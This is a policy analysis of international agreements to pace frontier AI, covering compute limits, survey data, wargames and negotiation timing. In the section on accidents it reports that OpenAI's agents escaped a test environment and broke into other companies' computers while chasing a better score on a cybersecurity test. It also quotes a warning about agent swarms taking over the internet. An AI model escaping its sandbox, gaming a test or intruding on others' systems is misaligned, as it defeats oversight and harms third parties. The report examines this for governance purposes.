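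The number of countries that must join an agreement depends on the limit it sets for training runs. Epoch AI counted roughly 20 million frontier chips. If these are distributed among countries in the same proportions as the largest supercomputers, about two million are outside the United States and China. A single project with all two million could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 15 days. But they belong to many owners in many countries, so an agreement between only the United States and China could hold for a while if the limit was 10²⁷. With a limit of 10²⁵, which 800 chips can exceed in a year, dozens of countries could host a violation and would have to join.

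States without frontier companies have their own reasons to want a place in international bodies on AI. An escaped agent or an engineered disease would reach them too. They can also lose access to AI through decisions they have no say in. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government held back Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a response to such differences in power. If a club offers these states only restrictions, they have good reason to buy Chinese models, host data centres for anyone who pays, and treat the club's safety rules as a way to keep them behind.

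A club can offer countries access to AI chips in return for cooperation, and this needn't be very expensive. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build AI capacity. If spent entirely on chips, the fund would buy 100,000 H100s, or about 0.5% of the world's frontier chips. Renting out access to chips would give the club more leverage than delivering them, but the recipients would want a guarantee that they would lose access only if they broke the rules.

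ICAO combines speed with broad membership better than the UN does. All 193 of its member states elect a Council of 36, with places for the countries most important in air transport and for every region. The Council can adopt a safety standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object. An AI body could let a small council containing the United States, China and the main chip-making countries tighten technical limits within days, subject to an objection by the full membership. Every member would vote on the budget and on access to models. The body would have to leave out ICAO's rule that members may depart from a standard if they notify the others, because an AI limit with that exception would fail as soon as one of the leading states used it.

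## Judging political support and timing

Even a well-designed agreement will fail if key governments and companies won't sign it. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when three things happen at once: people in power recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and political conditions favour action.

| | Rules for American companies | A limit agreed with China |
|---|---|---|
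| Recognised problem | Yes, in both parties and among the companies | Partly, since both governments talk about human control |
| Proposal ready | Several bills, and the Accord to build on | Private drafts such as MIRI's, but no published official text |
| Favourable politics | Better in Congress from January, though the president can veto a bill | Neither government has publicly offered to slow down |

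### What surveys show

Several surveys have found that most Americans want more caution. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) cover opinions about the pace of development. Gallup and Fox News asked people to choose between safety and speed, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes the Fox News poll. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers competition with other countries.

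Other surveys come from groups that take positions on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, and the AI Policy Institute, which published *AI Toplines* (2026), favours regulation. TechNet, a technology industry lobby group, commissioned the *National Tracking Poll* (2025).

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
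| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the United States? | 64% too quickly, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Gallup | US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Balara, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
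| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the United States leads in AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should the United States work with other countries on shared safety standards? | 55% support, 26% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Support an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe? | Just under two thirds support it |
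| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | Worried that other countries are moving faster on AI? | 69% worried |

Opinion about pace was almost the same in September as in February, although AI agents from OpenAI had broken into other companies' computers in between. The two pollsters asked slightly different questions, so this comparison could miss a small change, but it shows no sign of a large one.

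Wording has a much bigger effect. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Only 21% chose the ban over compulsory safety measures, which 66% preferred. An advocate could quote either level of support for the ban, but the 21% figure is a better guide to what voters want, because Congress is also considering less drastic rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

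International standards had 55% support overall, less than domestic safety rules, which respondents preferred to no regulation by 78% to 8%. But the institute read out arguments for and against international standards, including that China would continue without restrictions. Republicans still supported the standards by 49% to 33%. Because respondents heard both sides, the overall result is more informative about a real political campaign than one from a question that mentions only benefits.

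Many Americans also misjudge which country leads in AI. Pew found that 36% thought China was ahead and only 12% thought the United States was, while 33% were not sure. People who believe their country is behind may expect a slowdown to put it further behind, even if they think AI is moving too fast.

AI researchers are more divided than the public. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 35% thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, 38% faster progress, and 27% the current speed. AI agents couldn't do much research then, so the answers may be different now. There is less evidence about officials. A survey by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues found that most Republican local policymakers in the US had come to support AI regulation by 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but local officials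 don't negotiate treaties.

People in China are much more optimistic about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was mostly urban and better educated than the population, and the question was not about the pace of AI development or an international agreement. Public opinion has less influence on policy in China, so statements by its leaders are a better guide to what agreement the government would sign.

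### What public support predicts

A bill can fail even when most of the public supports it, because opponents often care more about an issue than supporters do and a minority of legislators can block a bill. After the Sandy Hook school shooting of December 2012, polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. In April 2013, a proposal to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed.

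Support can also fall when people learn what a policy would cost them. Gallup's poll mentioned slower AI development but not lower savings. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a third of American wealth is in shares tied to AI. If a slowdown reduced the value of those shares by 15%, American wealth would fall by about 5%.

Surveys are more useful for showing which positions politicians will find hard to defend. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, which fits Congress's repeated failure to pass such a ban. Labow found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Either party could therefore gain from taking up the issue.

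### The employees' letter and the White House

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatories in a copy made that day, 267 of them anonymous. A week later, Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman who backed the letter and called for mandatory rules, put the number above 1,300 in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

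The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It argued that AI research might soon become so automated that capabilities outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter did not call for a pause and that its signatories disagreed among themselves.

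The letter is good evidence that people who build frontier models take the danger seriously. Amodei signed it, OpenAI helped shape its wording, and Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The letter is weaker evidence of what AI employees in general think, because the signatories chose to sign and the companies have many more staff. Its request was also modest enough that people who opposed an immediate slowdown could support it.

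Trump has objected to slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). On this view, the United States should not hold back while it waits for an international agreement. He also objects to regulation itself. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), he wants AI companies to police themselves, and on the day six companies signed the Accord, he promised not to "stifle" the technology.

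The argument about China is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but weak against the employees' request, because developing ways to verify an agreement doesn't require anyone to slow down yet. That work could take years, so a government that waited for China to agree before starting would have no way to check compliance once China agreed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that at most one country can win such a race, and that it might not be the United States.

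### What happens in wargames

Wargames let people try out decisions that governments have not yet had to make. The longest-running series on AI races is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had up to 60.

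Players form four teams, two for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policies and decides how to spend its research effort. It can keep these choices secret. If a team deploys extremely powerful AI, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe, and earlier safety work affects the roll.

Several outcomes recurred:

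- Companies usually raced each other, and neglected safety in private while promoting it to governments.
- Players often divided into an American and a Chinese bloc. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader.
- Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. Usually at least one team broke it.
- No team delayed deploying its most powerful system over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.
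- Games went better when teams paused before reaching that stage and states coordinated early.

These results are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so finding that pattern in the games is partly circular. The same three people designed the game, ran it, judged players' actions and wrote the study. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and give no exact count of agreements or violations. Most players were from Europe or North America, so the Chinese team was usually made up of Westerners imagining what China would do.

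The game also makes cheating unusually attractive, because the facilitator secretly asks each team whether it wants to break the agreement, and teams have little to fear from retaliation near the end. Frequent violations don't show that most players were untrustworthy. If each of four teams had an 80% chance of complying, at least one would cheat in 59% of games.

The games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. For example, stolen models often upset the balance late in a game, so an agreement needs rules for what happens if someone steals a complying party's model.

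### Do accidents produce agreements?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training.

Much of what people now describe as a response was already under way.

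| Measure | Date | Connection with the incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to report serious incidents | August 2025 | Already law |
| US plan for voluntary model reviews | June 2026 | Earlier |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Agreed in May 2026 | Earlier, but the two governments agreed the incident channel afterwards |
| Employees' letter | 28 July | A week later, though Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause in June |
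| OpenAI's request for a stronger California law | August | A response to the incident |
| Amodei's three-step plan | 12 September | The incident was one of his two main reasons |
| Lawsuit over unauthorised computer access | 29 September | A direct result |
| The Accord | 29 September | Partly a response to a series of safety failures |

The incident made existing proposals more urgent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Amodei wrote that without stronger safeguards, a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

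Congress responded with investigations, and senators from both parties demanded information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions and said it was reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

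At a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend, Hawley proposed making developers pay for damage their systems cause. But Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. By early December, Congress had passed no new limit on AI development.

Earlier accidents had similar effects. In 1961 doctors linked the drug thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the following year Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, already had a bill. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on warning other countries of nuclear accidents. Agreeing on reactor safety was harder, and they did not adopt a convention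 on it until 1994.

These examples are biased toward accidents that led to reforms, because people remember those. The Soviet anthrax leak of 1979 led to denials but no inspections. An accident seems more likely to produce an agreement when everyone can see the cause, a proposal already exists and the remedy requires few sacrifices. Advocates should therefore draft in advance the rules they would want after a serious accident. But waiting for an accident would be a poor strategy, because the first serious one could be too large to recover from.

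### Negotiating time against AI progress

If the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during negotiations that last t months. The table uses four and seven months for d, the two ends of the UN panel's range.

| Measure | Period | Months | Growth if AI doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
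| Nuclear accident warning convention | Chernobyl to adoption in 1986 | 5 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| US–Soviet hotline | Cuban missile crisis to signature in 1963 | 8 | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| Montreal Protocol | Start of formal talks in December 1986 to adoption | 9 | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction to taking effect in January 2026 | 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| EU AI Act | Proposal in 2021 to duties for general-purpose models in 2025 | 52 | 170 times | 8,200 times |

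The larger numbers are only illustrative, because the trend may change and a longer task is not necessarily more dangerous. But a law that takes four years could easily come into force after the models it was written for are obsolete.

The two fastest agreements mainly required governments to exchange information. The Montreal Protocol restricted production, but governments had already spent several years discussing ozone and had signed a framework convention in 1985. START took nine years, which would be far too long for frontier AI. A fast agreement on AI limits would need most of its definitions, inspection methods and penalties ready before formal talks began.

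If Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months is right, AI agents could threaten the whole internet between March and September 2027. A treaty that negotiators have not yet drafted would be unlikely to take effect by then, but company commitments, emergency powers and existing bills could.

### What waiting costs

Waiting can lead to a better agreement, because researchers learn more about the risks and improve verification. It also leaves a period without protection. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over the next H months, an agreement now would cut it by a fraction a, and one signed after T months would cut it by b. Waiting is better only if

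b × (H − T) > a × H.

If H is 36 months, waiting 12 months is worthwhile only if the later agreement would be at least 1.5 times as effective. If H is 18 months, it would have to be at least three times as effective. Waiting is less harmful if most of the danger comes later, and more harmful if the chance to agree may disappear. A change of president could end American interest, and more developers may reach dangerous capabilities in the meantime.

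Parties can sometimes start with a weak agreement that requires incident reports and outside checks and sets a date for considering stricter limits. But the first agreement may make a stronger one seem unnecessary. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw this in some games, where players acted on AI safety early and then turned to other goals.

### Harms an agreement can do

An agreement can make people feel safer than they are. Suppose it halves a danger that makes up a fifth of the total risk, so overall risk falls by 10%. If governments and companies then relax and the other dangers grow by more than an eighth, the world ends up less safe than before. Karpf fears that embedded evaluators without government backing will have this effect. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company Enron's accounts before its collapse in 2001, and expects poorly paid evaluators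 to hope for jobs at the companies they check.

Evaluators can find problems even without legal powers, as they have at OpenAI, but outsiders may still take their presence as a sign that a model is safe. Every public report should therefore list what the evaluators could not examine, and officials should not treat an audit as proof of safety.

Agreements can also protect companies that are already ahead. If everyone develops at half speed, a challenger needs twice as long to reach the leader's present level, and the leader has longer to win customers. Limits that apply only to the most capable models reduce this problem, but they may increase the number of companies at the frontier, which can make racing worse.

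A system strong enough to stop a dangerous project could also be used to control harmless ones. Officials might use chip records to watch political opponents, or give favoured companies permission to train models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise governments to examine even nationalisation early, with ample safeguards, so they do not have to improvise it in a crisis. But a leader who wanted to keep power could misuse a plan for taking over AI companies.

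Supporters of an agreement reply that a race can concentrate power too, since the winner may gain capabilities that nobody else has. That is a reason to compare the two dangers, but it does not make an agreement's powers safe. Courts, expiry dates and inspectors from several countries would make them safer. So would a promise that whoever develops advanced AI first will respect other states' independence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think such a promise was critical because fear of domination often led players to attack, but they admit they don't know how to make it credible.

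The last harm is losing a lead to countries outside the agreement. If the United States had a seven-month lead over China and slowed down alone, it could gain at most seven extra months before China caught up, whether it stopped completely for seven months or worked at half speed for 14. That could still be worthwhile if researchers had specific safety problems to solve.

Many measures would use up little or none of that lead. Companies can report incidents, give evaluators access and protect their models from theft while developing at nearly full speed. Better security may even lengthen the lead by preventing rivals from stealing models.
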